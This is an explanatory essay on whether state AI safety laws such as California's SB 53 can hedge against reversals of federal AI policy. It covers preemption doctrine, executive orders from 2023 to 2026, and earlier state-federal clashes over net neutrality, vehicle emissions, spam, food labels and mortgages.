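# State AI laws as a hedge against federal policy reversal in the United States

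## Who makes AI rules in the United States, and what changed in 2025

In the United States, both the federal government and the states can make rules for AI. Federal policy on AI safety has so far come mostly from presidents, and it changed direction when Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden in January 2025. A few states, including California and New York, have passed safety laws for companies that train the most capable models. Some people value these laws as a hedge, a second source of protection in case federal policy fails. They offer little protection if the federal government can override them, and how far it can do so is a question of constitutional law that long predates AI.

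### State power and federal supremacy

American states can regulate AI without federal permission because they hold the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general authority and must base each statute on a power listed in the Constitution, such as the power over interstate commerce. *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that in 2025 legislators introduced AI bills in all fifty states, and 38 states adopted or enacted AI laws.

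The Supremacy Clause limits this freedom by making federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", which state judges must follow. When valid federal law displaces a state law, lawyers call it preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for the Congressional Research Service (the nonpartisan research staff of Congress), sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption and two kinds of implied preemption, field and conflict.

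In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress passes a statute that explicitly bars states from regulating something. For instance, the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier", and the Supreme Court held that it preempted a state's attempt to enforce guidelines on how airlines advertise fares.

How much state law a preemption clause displaces depends on its exact wording. "Related to" is broad. The railroad safety statute uses a narrower phrase, under which states lose their power to regulate only once a federal rule is "covering the subject matter". In a suit over a collision at a crossing, the Court held that federal speed limits displaced the claim that the train had been going too fast, but that federal rules on crossings did not displace the claim about poor warning devices. Congress often borrows preemption clauses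 from older statutes, so these readings are a fair guide to how courts would treat a similar clause about AI. The Court has also held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to states, so a preemption clause must give private parties a right or place a restriction on them, however its drafters phrase it.

Courts can infer field preemption even when a federal statute has no preemption clause. They do so where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. Alien registration is the standard example. In 2012 the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted an Arizona statute that made it a state crime to break the federal rule on carrying registration papers, even though the statute supported the federal rule.

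The Supreme Court has warned against inferring field preemption too quickly because the consequence is so severe. A long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself, and some fields are narrow. Federal law occupies the field of nuclear safety, yet in 1983 the Court let California delay new nuclear plants until a state agency was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because the state's reasons were economic. In a case about natural gas pipelines, the Court held that state antitrust claims fell outside the federal field because antitrust law covered all businesses and did not single out gas companies. That reasoning favors the general consumer protection laws that state attorneys general now use against AI companies.

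Conflict preemption applies when nobody can obey both the federal and the state law, or when a company could obey both but the state law is an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. The Court illustrated the first situation with a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8 percent. Together, these would leave grocers no avocado they could lawfully sell. In the second situation, judges must infer a purpose that may appear nowhere in the statute's text. Justices Thomas and Gorsuch want to abandon this test for that reason, though as of 2023 theirs was a minority view.

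When it is unclear whether a federal law overrides state law, courts sometimes favor the states by presuming that Congress did not intend to displace their police power unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". But Adkins and colleagues show that the Supreme Court has applied this presumption erratically, and since a 2016 decision several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to express preemption clauses. A state defending its AI law against an explicit federal ban therefore could not count on the presumption.

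### Floors and ceilings

A federal rule can be a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. For example, if Congress required AI developers to report serious accidents within fifteen days, a state could require reports within three days only if the federal rule were a floor.

Congress can set a floor with a savings clause, which protects some state laws from preemption. The one in the federal hazardous waste statute lets states impose stricter requirements. A ceiling can arise without an explicit provision. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiffs argued under state law that Honda had been negligent in designing a car without a driver's airbag. Federal regulations at the time let carmakers choose among several restraint systems, because the Department of Transportation wanted a "variety and mix" of systems to hold down costs and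 give the public time to accept airbags. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because a state-law duty to install airbags would have defeated this plan. Eleven years later, it allowed a similar claim about rear seatbelts because giving carmakers a choice was not a significant federal aim in that case.

For anyone who relies on state law as a hedge, whether a federal AI statute sets a floor or a ceiling matters more than how strict it is. A weak statute that set only a floor would leave strong state laws in force, but one that set a ceiling would remove them and put little in their place.

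### What an executive order can and cannot do

This doctrine depends on there being a federal law, and there is very little federal law on AI safety. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no general AI safety statute. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) described the situation in much the same way in April. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still listed mandatory testing of AI models only as a proposal before Congress.

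Presidents have filled the gap with executive orders, which are written directives, mostly to federal officials. An order can have the force of law, but only if it draws on a power that the president holds under the Constitution or that Congress has delegated, as Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021). Presidents have no general power to cancel state statutes. A president can therefore announce a policy and tell agencies to pursue it, but generally cannot preempt state law by executive order, as Bullock (2025) explains in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws does not purport to void any of them; it directs federal officials to act against them by other means. Sehgal (2026), in *AI Executive Order Presentation*, told Vermont's legislature that a federal regulation can preempt state law even though an executive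 order cannot. But the agency needs authority from Congress to issue such a regulation.

Executive orders are also easy to undo, since any president may revoke those of earlier presidents. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives an example from labor policy. In April 1992, President George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in February 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton's in February 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush's in January 2009, each within weeks of taking over from a president of the other party. A state statute stays in force, whoever is president, until the state's legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or federal law preempts it.

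### The reversal of 2025

AI policy has followed the same pattern. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long document on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. Its firmest demand on AI companies was a duty to report. As printed in the Federal Register (2023), the order told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular information from any company developing a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. The companies had to disclose:

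- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they kept those weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behavior. Until official testing guidance existed, this included any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to obtain, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

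Until Commerce set its own definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for legal authority. Companies had to give the government their test results, but this part of the order did not require them to wait for approval before releasing a model.

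On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order, which had lasted less than fifteen months. The revocation took no special effort. The order was one of 78 Biden orders and memoranda that Trump rescinded that day, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

On January 23, Trump replaced Biden's order with Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that hindered the new policy, so that the agencies could suspend, revise or rescind them. This review mattered because revoking an order does not automatically erase the regulations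 and guidance that agencies have already issued under it.

One part of Biden's order survived in state law. The order inspired the high computing thresholds that state bills often use to identify the largest developers, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, uses the order's threshold of 10^26 operations.

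In 2025 the administration also renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's unit for testing advanced models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CSIS treats this as part of a wider retreat from the word "safety", and notes that Britain renamed its own institute and that the international AI safety summits changed their title too. The center's work changed less than its name. It still tests models, and by mid-2026 it had agreements to evaluate new systems from five leading developers before release.

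America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, was more consequential for the states. It opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation". It recommended that federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, and limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. It also recommended that the Federal Communications Commission examine whether state AI regulations interfere with the commission's work. The plan included some safety measures as well, calling for research on controlling AI systems and for federal evaluation of national security risks in frontier models.

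Revoking Biden's order and pressing the states to drop their own rules are different kinds of reversal, and a hedge has to handle each differently. In a federal withdrawal, such as the January 2025 revocation, the federal government drops its safety rules and leaves the states alone. In a federal override, it also acts to stop states from keeping or enforcing their own rules. The Action Plan was a step toward an override, although its recommendations do not bind the states.

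### A partial shift in 2026

The administration became less confident in the spring of 2026 that AI needed little oversight. In April, Anthropic released a model called Mythos with restricted access. The model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then said the White House was studying an order that would require future models with serious security implications to be "proven safe" before release.

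The resulting order was much milder. Trump declined to sign one version on May 21 because he did not like the text, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models*. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service observed that a scheme like this leaves a gap whenever a major developer decides not to take part.

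Ten days later, the government did use compulsion. According to CSIS, a June 12 export control directive blocked non-U.S. citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. So the administration was willing to act forcefully when a particular model alarmed it, but it had still not given developers a general safety rule they could know in advance.

Trump's tone on AI changed in the fall, though not consistently. On September 14, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Less than three weeks later, he announced a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The announcement followed a meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) lists the group's leaders as Director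 of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, as Carter reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

These are senior people, but it is unclear what they can do. Trump said that the force would coordinate the government's efforts to keep the United States in the lead and would protect American lives, but he did not describe its powers, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out the next day. Its one early institutional tie is to the Justice Department, which set up its own task force in November to coordinate criminal and civil AI cases. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that this group is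 the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force.

Trump's remarks on regulation that month were mixed. In early November, Reuters reported that he did not "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. On November 19, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. By then, the requirement to report large training runs had been gone for twenty-two months, and neither the June order nor the announcement of the new force had restored it.

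## The argument that state law can serve as a hedge

A hedge is a second source of protection, and its value depends on how well it works after the first fails. A state AI law that copied a federal rule might look redundant for years but would still be a good hedge if it stayed in force after the federal government dropped the rule. Even a stricter state law would be a poor hedge if Congress could cancel it and the federal rule in the same bill.

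A hedge also has to be in place before it is needed. Biden's reporting duty ended on January 20, 2025. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, a year ahead of New York's similar RAISE Act, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). For more than eleven months, neither the federal duty nor SB 53 was in force. SB 53 has since partly replaced the federal duty.

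The idea of hedging with state law comes largely from climate policy, where federal rules have also changed with elections. Buzbee (2017), in *Federalism Hedging, Entrenchment, and the Climate Challenge*, recommends leaving room for both federal and state regulation, partly because a web of rules with the same aim is more stable than a single rule. Farber (2025), in *Climate Policy Havens*, describes how states that favored climate action prepared after the 2024 election to limit the damage to federal policy and protect their own ability to act. States have tried something similar with net neutrality and vehicle emissions.

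### Other uses of state law

Some supporters of state AI laws want a hedge against federal policy reversal, while others want states to do the job of federal law indefinitely. State laws can be a useful hedge even if they are a poor substitute for federal law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argued that the case for federal regulation is strongest in model development, because the industry is national and the federal government is building expertise that nobody else has. Someone who agrees can still want state rules for the years when the federal government does not use that expertise.

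A state law can also be a trial run for a federal one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes this use when it refers to California providing a "blueprint" for policies beyond its borders. The Carnegie Endowment likewise thought that state experiments with transparency rules could be valuable in the near term. A trial run succeeds when Congress adopts the rule nationally, and Congress could then abolish the state version without losing anything the trial was meant to achieve. But abolishing it would defeat the purpose of a hedge, because no state rule would remain if a later government dropped the federal one.

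Finally, a state law can be a bargaining chip. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, used climate change to show how early state regulation can make opposing interest groups ask for federal rules at the same time. Environmentalists and state governments want a federal standard that spreads the cost and solves a collective action problem. Industry may want one to displace the state rules, which the literature calls defensive preemption. States and their allies can then offer to trade their laws for a better federal statute, but a state that makes this trade no longer has its law as a hedge.

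One statute can serve several of these purposes for a while. In the 2000s, after a Republican president barred federal money for embryonic stem cell research, Democrats in eight states passed laws to fund and promote it (Bulman-Pozen, *Partisan Federalism*, 2014). The state money was a hedge while the ban lasted, and when a Democrat became president, he brought federal policy into line with the state laws. But these purposes can lead supporters to different decisions when Congress offers a national AI standard on condition that the states give up theirs. A supporter who wanted a trial run or a bargaining chip might accept, while one who wanted a hedge would first ask what would remain if a later administration stopped enforcing the national standard.

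### The premises

The argument that state law can hedge against a federal reversal on AI safety has six premises:

1. States keep acting when Washington reverses.
2. Their laws reach the companies that matter, wherever those companies are based.
3. The laws require something useful, and someone enforces them.
4. Washington cannot easily remove them.
5. The states do not reverse at the same time. Colorado, which repealed its own AI Act, is a reminder that they can.
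6. The cost is bearable.

The argument depends on all of these factors. A strict law has no effect if its enforcers have no staff, and a well-enforced law has little effect if it doesn't apply to the leading developers. Cost differs from the other factors because companies and state agencies pay it every year, even when strong federal rules make the state law redundant.

### Withdrawal, override and replacement

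The fourth premise matters more for some kinds of federal reversal than for others. After a federal withdrawal like the one of January 2025, state laws stay in force, because federal law can preempt state law but "the absence of federal law cannot" (Rubenstein, *Federalism & Algorithms*, 2025). A hedge can work well in this case if the other premises hold.

The clearest example of a federal override is the moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 and Congress later dropped. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), it would have barred states from enforcing virtually any law regulating AI. Under a moratorium that broad, SB 53 could remain law in California but have no effect. State and federal protection would then fail together and for the same reason, which is what a hedge is supposed to avoid.

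An override can also be informal. In *How the Executive Branch Is Reshaping AI Federalism*, Ko and Stroud (2026) use the term "managed federalism" for a system in which states keep their legal authority but federal pressure discourages them from using it. They cite a Utah bill that would have imposed safety and transparency duties on AI developers. It won unanimous support in committee, then failed after federal officials and industry groups opposed it. They also report that interest in an Arizona proposal on labeling deceptive AI media, which they had discussed with legislators, faded after Trump's December 2025 order, though they concede that the order may explain only part of this. A count of state laws that the federal government has struck down omits bills that fail before becoming law, so it understates how much federal pressure weakens the hedge.

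Replacing state laws with a weaker national standard that states may not exceed is harder to recognize as a reversal, because Congress may present it as progress. If Congress set a thirty-day deadline for reporting safety incidents and barred states from setting shorter ones, New York's 72-hour deadline would no longer apply, but states that had no deadline would see an improvement. The statute would bind the states whoever was president, while enforcement of the federal deadline would depend heavily on the administration in office. If a later president lost interest, companies could report late or not at all, and the states could not step in.

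### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows why survival matters so much. The figures here are only an illustration. Suppose that strong federal rules are in force half the time and provide one unit of protection. State rules supply 40% of that value, but they matter only when the federal rules have lapsed. Let *p* be the share of the time in which federal rules hold, *s* the chance that state rules survive a federal lapse, and *v* their value relative to the federal rules. Then:

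expected protection = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *s* × *v*

Without state rules, expected protection is 0.50. If state rules survive 80% of federal lapses, it rises to 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.40, or 0.66. If the threat of override cuts their survival to 40%, it rises to 0.58. The hedge adds half as much protection in the second case, even though the state rules are equally strict in both.

The chance that state rules survive has to be measured during federal lapses. For example, if state rules are always in force while federal rules hold, but survive only 40% of lapses, they might be in force 70% of the time overall. Putting 70% into the formula would give 0.64 and overstate the value of the hedge, because for most of the time that state rules were in force, federal rules were too.

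Whether the hedge is worth having also depends on its cost. If state rules imposed a constant cost of 0.10 on the same scale, they would break even at 50% survival. They would be worth having at 80%, where they add 0.16, but not at 40%, where they add 0.08. Few people would agree on how to put compliance costs and the risk of catastrophe on one scale, but anyone who supports or opposes the hedge is comparing them in some way.

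### What theories of federalism contribute

The oldest source for the argument is *Federalist 51*, James Madison's February 1788 essay defending the proposed Constitution. Madison wrote that the American people divide their power first between two governments and then among the separate departments of each. He said "a double security arises to the rights of the people" because the two governments will control each other and each will control itself.

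Madison's argument supports the hedge only in part. He was worried about a government taking power it should not have, while states that pass AI safety laws after a federal withdrawal are responding to a government that does too little. The structure he described still helps these states, because their legislators hold office independently of Congress and the president and can act without federal consent. But his argument gives no particular reason to expect state legislators to act.

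Supporters of state action also often cite Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that Oklahoma could not limit the number of ice companies in order to control competition. Brandeis wrote that a single state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* sets the passage in context. Brandeis's argument supports letting states go first, but it does not follow that Congress should leave their rules in place once the experiment has succeeded.

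Supporters of one national standard argue that a state's experiments in regulating frontier AI could put other states at risk. A commentary on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation contrasts such regulation with California's rules on pork, which the Supreme Court upheld in 2023. Farmers can build new pens for the Californian market, but a developer cannot sensibly train a separate frontier model for each state, so one state's preferences could decide what all Americans can use. This is a serious objection to any state law that dictates how developers build models. It has less force against a law like SB 53, which mainly requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A Carnegie Endowment survey in September 2025 found that state proposals aimed at AI developers mostly concerned transparency.

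Bulman-Pozen and Gerken (2009), in *Uncooperative Federalism*, study how states that carry out federal programs use that position to resist federal policy, for instance by refusing to enforce the parts of the Patriot Act they considered unconstitutional. They argue that states have this power because the federal government depends on state officials to run its programs, because those officials work closely with federal administrators and know the system from inside, and because they also answer to their own voters.

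Little of this leverage exists in AI safety, since there is no federal safety program for the states to run. State officials have their own voters, but the federal government does not rely on them to oversee frontier developers and loses nothing if they stop. Bulman-Pozen and Gerken describe the power of states that do run federal programs as "contingent on the national government's choice not to eliminate it". The theory would matter more if Congress passed an AI statute and gave state officials a part in enforcing it, because they would then keep some influence even under a federal ceiling.

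Bulman-Pozen's theory of partisan federalism better explains why states act at all. She argues that states oppose federal policy mainly because the party opposing the president governs them, and that nothing inherent in a state makes it a rival of Washington. Republican officials in 27 states sued to block Barack Obama's health care law in 2010, and no Democratic state official joined them. The theory supports the first premise, since under most presidents the opposing party will control some states and have a motive to act. It also supports the fifth, because those states are the least likely to follow a president's change of policy.

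Gardner (2014) accepts this description but fears that partisan federalism undermines the protection of liberty that American federalism was designed to provide. A similar worry applies to AI. If states resist only when the other party holds the White House, the hedge guards against a change of party in Washington but offers much less if both parties lose interest in AI safety at once.

### Whether state laws provoke the override

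Partisanship is also the basis of critics' best argument against the hedge. If California and New York pass AI laws in opposition to a Republican president, the president has reason to treat those laws as an attack and use federal power against them. The administration most likely to drop federal safety rules would then also be the most eager to remove state ones. In the worked example, the state laws' chance of survival would fall from 80% toward 40% partly because the states had acted. DeShazo and Freeman's work on climate suggests industry would add to the pressure.

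The events of 2025 fit this account only loosely. The December order against state AI laws came less than three months after California enacted SB 53. But the House had passed its moratorium in May, before SB 53 or the RAISE Act became law, so neither law could have provoked it, though other state AI laws may have.

An attempted override can also fail. The president generally cannot preempt state law alone, and members of the president's party in Congress do not always support preemption. In July 2025, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year moratorium, as *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) notes. Some Republican state politicians also support AI safety laws, including Doug Fiefia, who sponsored the Utah bill. Bulman-Pozen describes the same kind of disagreement among Democrats under Obama, when Massachusetts, New York and Illinois resisted one of the administration's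 immigration programs. But Fiefia's bill failed, so disagreement within a party does not guarantee that a state will act.

Bulman-Pozen also points out that only some states have to challenge the federal government for federalism to work as a check. For AI safety, one or two large states may therefore be enough if their laws apply to the main developers. Federal pressure that discourages legislators in Utah or Arizona narrows the hedge, but it does not remove the laws of California and New York.

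Even a successful federal override would often leave the country no worse off than if the states had done nothing, since either way there would be no state rules on frontier AI. The exception is an override that also reaches laws other than the ones that provoked it. The House moratorium, for example, would have overridden older and less controversial state AI rules along with the new ones. This risk is the strongest reason for states to consider how the federal government will react before they legislate.

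On balance, the objection makes state rules less likely to survive, but it does not defeat the argument for having them. However, partisan support for state power is unreliable. Bulman-Pozen cites polls from 1987 and 2007, under Republican presidents, in which more than 70% of Democrats agreed that the federal government should run only what cannot be run locally. Under Obama, the figure fell by nearly twenty points. Some people who now defend state AI laws might therefore accept a federal ceiling from a president they trusted, and that ceiling would still bind the states under the next president.

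## Earlier cases in which state law met a federal reversal

In several fields besides AI, states have tried to preserve policies that the federal government opposed. One of the resulting laws lasted a month, while another is still in force years later. The disputes over net neutrality and vehicle emissions are the closest parallels to AI because they followed changes of president. In disputes over spam, food labels and mortgages, federal officials displaced state rules that went further than federal ones.

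### Net neutrality

Net neutrality rules forbid internet providers from blocking websites, slowing down some traffic or charging for priority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could impose such rules only if it classified broadband as a "telecommunications service", over which federal law gives it wide powers, rather than an "information service", over which it has little authority. The FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015 under Obama, as an information service in December 2017 under Trump, and as a telecommunications service again in 2024 under Biden.

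The FCC's 2017 decision repealed the federal net neutrality rules and also tried to stop states from replacing them. California responded in 2018 with SB 822, which essentially copied the FCC's 2015 rules but applied them only to service for customers in California. Industry groups and the Justice Department sued, and California agreed not to enforce the law while a challenge to the FCC's decision was under way.

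In that challenge, *Mozilla v. FCC*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the repeal in October 2019 but struck down the ban on state rules. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Appellate Court Largely Upholds FCC's Order Repealing Most Net Neutrality Rules* (2019) called the decision a total victory for the FCC except on this point. The exception mattered a great deal to California. An agency can preempt state law only within the authority that Congress has given it, and the FCC had given up its authority over net neutrality when it reclassified broadband.

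The Justice Department withdrew its suit against California after Biden took office, but the industry groups continued their challenge. They relied on a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court held that Washington State could not ban large oil tankers from Puget Sound because the Secretary of Transportation had the power to ban them and had chosen not to. The groups argued that the FCC's decision to leave broadband alone should have the same effect.

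The Ninth Circuit rejected the comparison in *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) because the Secretary had declined to use an existing power, whereas the FCC no longer had the power at all. The court found a closer match in a 1986 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let the FCC override state rules on telephone companies' accounts, because Congress had denied the commission authority over that subject. A federal policy favoring light regulation could not by itself preempt California's law.

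This was a strong but provisional result for California. The court had only refused to block SB 822 before trial, and one of the three judges wrote separately to warn litigants against using such appeals to learn a court's view of the merits. The Congressional Research Service's *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022) noted that the decision binds only courts within the Ninth Circuit, which also covers Washington and Oregon, two states with their own net neutrality laws. States in other circuits might do worse. The Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services* cites 2007 and 2018 rulings in which the Eighth Circuit held that state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of nonregulation. Judge Stephen Williams, who dissented in *Mozilla*, thought that state rules would make the FCC's deregulation "meaningless".

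On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit struck down the net neutrality rules that the FCC had restored the year before, holding that broadband is an information service and not a telecommunications service. Davis Polk's *Sixth Circuit, applying Loper Bright, rejects FCC's net neutrality regulations* explains that courts had previously accepted both classifications because they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. A future president can therefore no longer bring the rules back by appointing new commissioners, and Congress would have to act.

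Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality* reported that state net neutrality laws stayed in effect after the ruling. If other courts follow *Mozilla*, the Sixth Circuit's decision also makes those laws safer, because an FCC without authority over net neutrality cannot preempt them. The state laws began as a hedge and are now the only net neutrality protections Americans have, so people in states without such a law are unprotected.

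However, the hedge was slow to start working. California could not enforce SB 822 until early 2021, more than three years after the FCC's vote, when a district court refused to block the law.

### Vehicle emissions

California's power to regulate car emissions has proved easier to attack than its power over broadband, though it is older and looks more secure. In 1967 Congress took over emission standards for new vehicles because carmakers feared a patchwork of state rules. It made an exception for California, which had started its own program a decade earlier. The state may set stricter standards if the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) grants a waiver of federal preemption.

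The EPA must grant California a waiver for its vehicle emission standards unless it finds that California acted arbitrarily in judging them to be as protective as the federal ones, that the state does not need them to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions", or that they are inconsistent with a part of the Clean Air Act on federal standards. Since 1977, other states have been free to copy California's standards. According to *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, a September 2026 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the EPA has granted California more than 100 waivers and denied only one in full. By May 2025, seventeen other states and the District of Columbia had adopted some of California's standards, and the state's air regulator estimated that the states following them accounted for about 40% of new light-vehicle registrations.

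In September 2019, Trump's first administration withdrew the part of a 2013 waiver that let California regulate greenhouse gases from cars and require zero-emission cars. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen then made agreements with the state to keep reducing emissions. The companies had already invested in cleaner fleets, and they expected demand for electric cars to grow. The agreements preserved part of the state rules' effect for the two and a half years until Biden's EPA restored the waiver in March 2022.

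The second attempt began in February 2025, when the EPA relabeled three newer waivers as "rules" and sent them to Congress under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 statute that lets Congress cancel recent agency rules by simple majority, without the 60 votes most bills need in the Senate. One of the waivers covered California's requirement that electric vehicles make up 35% of new car sales in 2026 and 100% in 2035. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) noted that nobody had used the act against California's waivers before.

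The Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress on what the act covers, concluded that Congress could not use it in this way because a waiver is a decision about one state's request, not a rule. The Senate's parliamentarian agreed. The Senate approved a procedural point that let it proceed anyway, and Trump signed the three resolutions on June 12, 2025.

Cancellation by this route is much harder to undo than the 2019 withdrawal. Under the act, an agency may not reissue a canceled rule in "substantially the same form" unless Congress passes a new law allowing it. A future president who supports California could not simply restore the waivers the way Biden's EPA did in 2022.

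California and ten other states sued on the day Trump signed the resolutions. The Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States* lists their claims, including that the EPA's relabeling of the waivers was a pretext and that the resolutions violate the separation of powers. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Defends Move to Deny California's Vehicle Emissions Waivers* (2025) quotes the government's answer: "California lost a vote in Congress. That does not violate the law." At a hearing in February 2026, the judge seemed open to dismissing some of the states' claims, according to Law360's *State of California et al v. United States of America et al*. The case was still pending in early November.

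Meanwhile, the EPA targeted older waivers, sending four to Congress in June 2026, including one from 2009, and two more in July. EPA (2026) said it was correcting earlier administrations' failure to submit them. Judge Beryl Howell was not persuaded, because the waivers state that they are not rules. On September 2 she ordered the agency to withdraw or correct its relabeling of the waivers as rules and to give that relabeling no effect (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*, 2026).

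The administration appealed within two weeks, and senior Republican senators asked the appeals court on November 4 to overturn the order. By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal these waivers under its fast-track rules (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). The injunction therefore protected California while fast-track repeal was still possible, even if the appeals court later overturns it.

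The federal government has moved against federal and state vehicle standards together. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts v. EPA* records that the EPA repealed its own greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, along with the finding on which they rested, and that more than twenty states challenged the repeal in March 2026. That same month, the federal government sued to eliminate California's older clean-car rules. An administration that opposes a policy has reason to remove every version of it, so a state law that needs federal permission is weakest as a hedge when federal policy reverses.

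### Spam, food labels and mortgages

In the early 2000s most states had laws against unwanted commercial email. California's, among the strictest, banned such email unless the recipient had agreed in advance, and was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. Law Journal Newsletters' *CAN SPAM Act* (2004) reports that email marketers responded by lobbying Congress for a milder national law that would preempt state laws.

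The CAN-SPAM Act, signed on December 16, 2003, let companies send unsolicited email until the recipient asked them to stop. Congress justified a national rule partly by finding that an email address does not reveal where its owner lives, so honest businesses could not tell which state's law to follow. The act overrode state laws written specifically for commercial email, except those that prohibit "falsity or deception", and left general state law, such as trespass and contract law, in place. Washington State kept its spam law because it dealt only with deception.

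How much protection Californians lost is uncertain. In *Preemption of State Spam Laws by the Federal CAN-SPAM Act*, Ford (2005) judged the federal law weaker than some state laws and noted that it gave individuals no right to sue. He cited a security company's finding that only 1% of spam complied with the act seven months after it took effect. But 36 states had passed antispam laws by then, and Ford judged that those had no significant effect either, because spammers hide their identities and often work from overseas. California's ban might have had the same problem.

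Vermont's law on genetically engineered food was in force only briefly. Act 120, the first such law in the country, required labels from July 1, 2016. The state had spent two years defending it in court against the food industry. On July 7 the Senate voted 63–30 for a national disclosure standard that preempted state labels, and President Obama signed it on July 29. By August 2 the state's attorney general had stopped enforcing Act 120, according to High (2016).

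Congress gave the Department of Agriculture two years to write the national rules, so for a time neither Vermont nor the federal government required labels. Some effects of Vermont's law outlasted it. Many companies had begun to label their products, the attorney general said in Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law*. Others had paused shipments to the state, according to *Vermont Will Not Enforce Food Labeling Law*, a notice from the dairy trade association IDFA.

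A federal agency displaced state mortgage laws without a new act of Congress. Several states, including Georgia and North Carolina, had passed predatory-lending laws that restricted abusive terms in high-cost home loans. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a rule exempting those banks from much of this state law. Unlike the FCC in 2017, the Comptroller had broad power from Congress over the companies it was regulating. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that national banks' mortgage subsidiaries were also exempt from state supervision. In 2010, after the mortgage crisis, Congress narrowed the Comptroller's power to preempt state law.

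### Why some state rules survived

| Dispute | Who acted in Washington | Did the state need federal permission? | What happened to the state rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality, 2017 | An agency without authority | No | Survived, after a delay |
| Vehicle emissions, 2019 | An agency with authority over waivers | Yes | Lapsed in part, restored in 2022 |
| Vehicle emissions, 2025 | Congress | Yes | Blocked, with a lawsuit pending |
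| Spam, 2003 | Congress | No | Mostly displaced |
| Food labels, 2016 | Congress | No | Displaced after a month |
| Mortgages, 2004 | An agency with authority over banks | No | Displaced for national banks |

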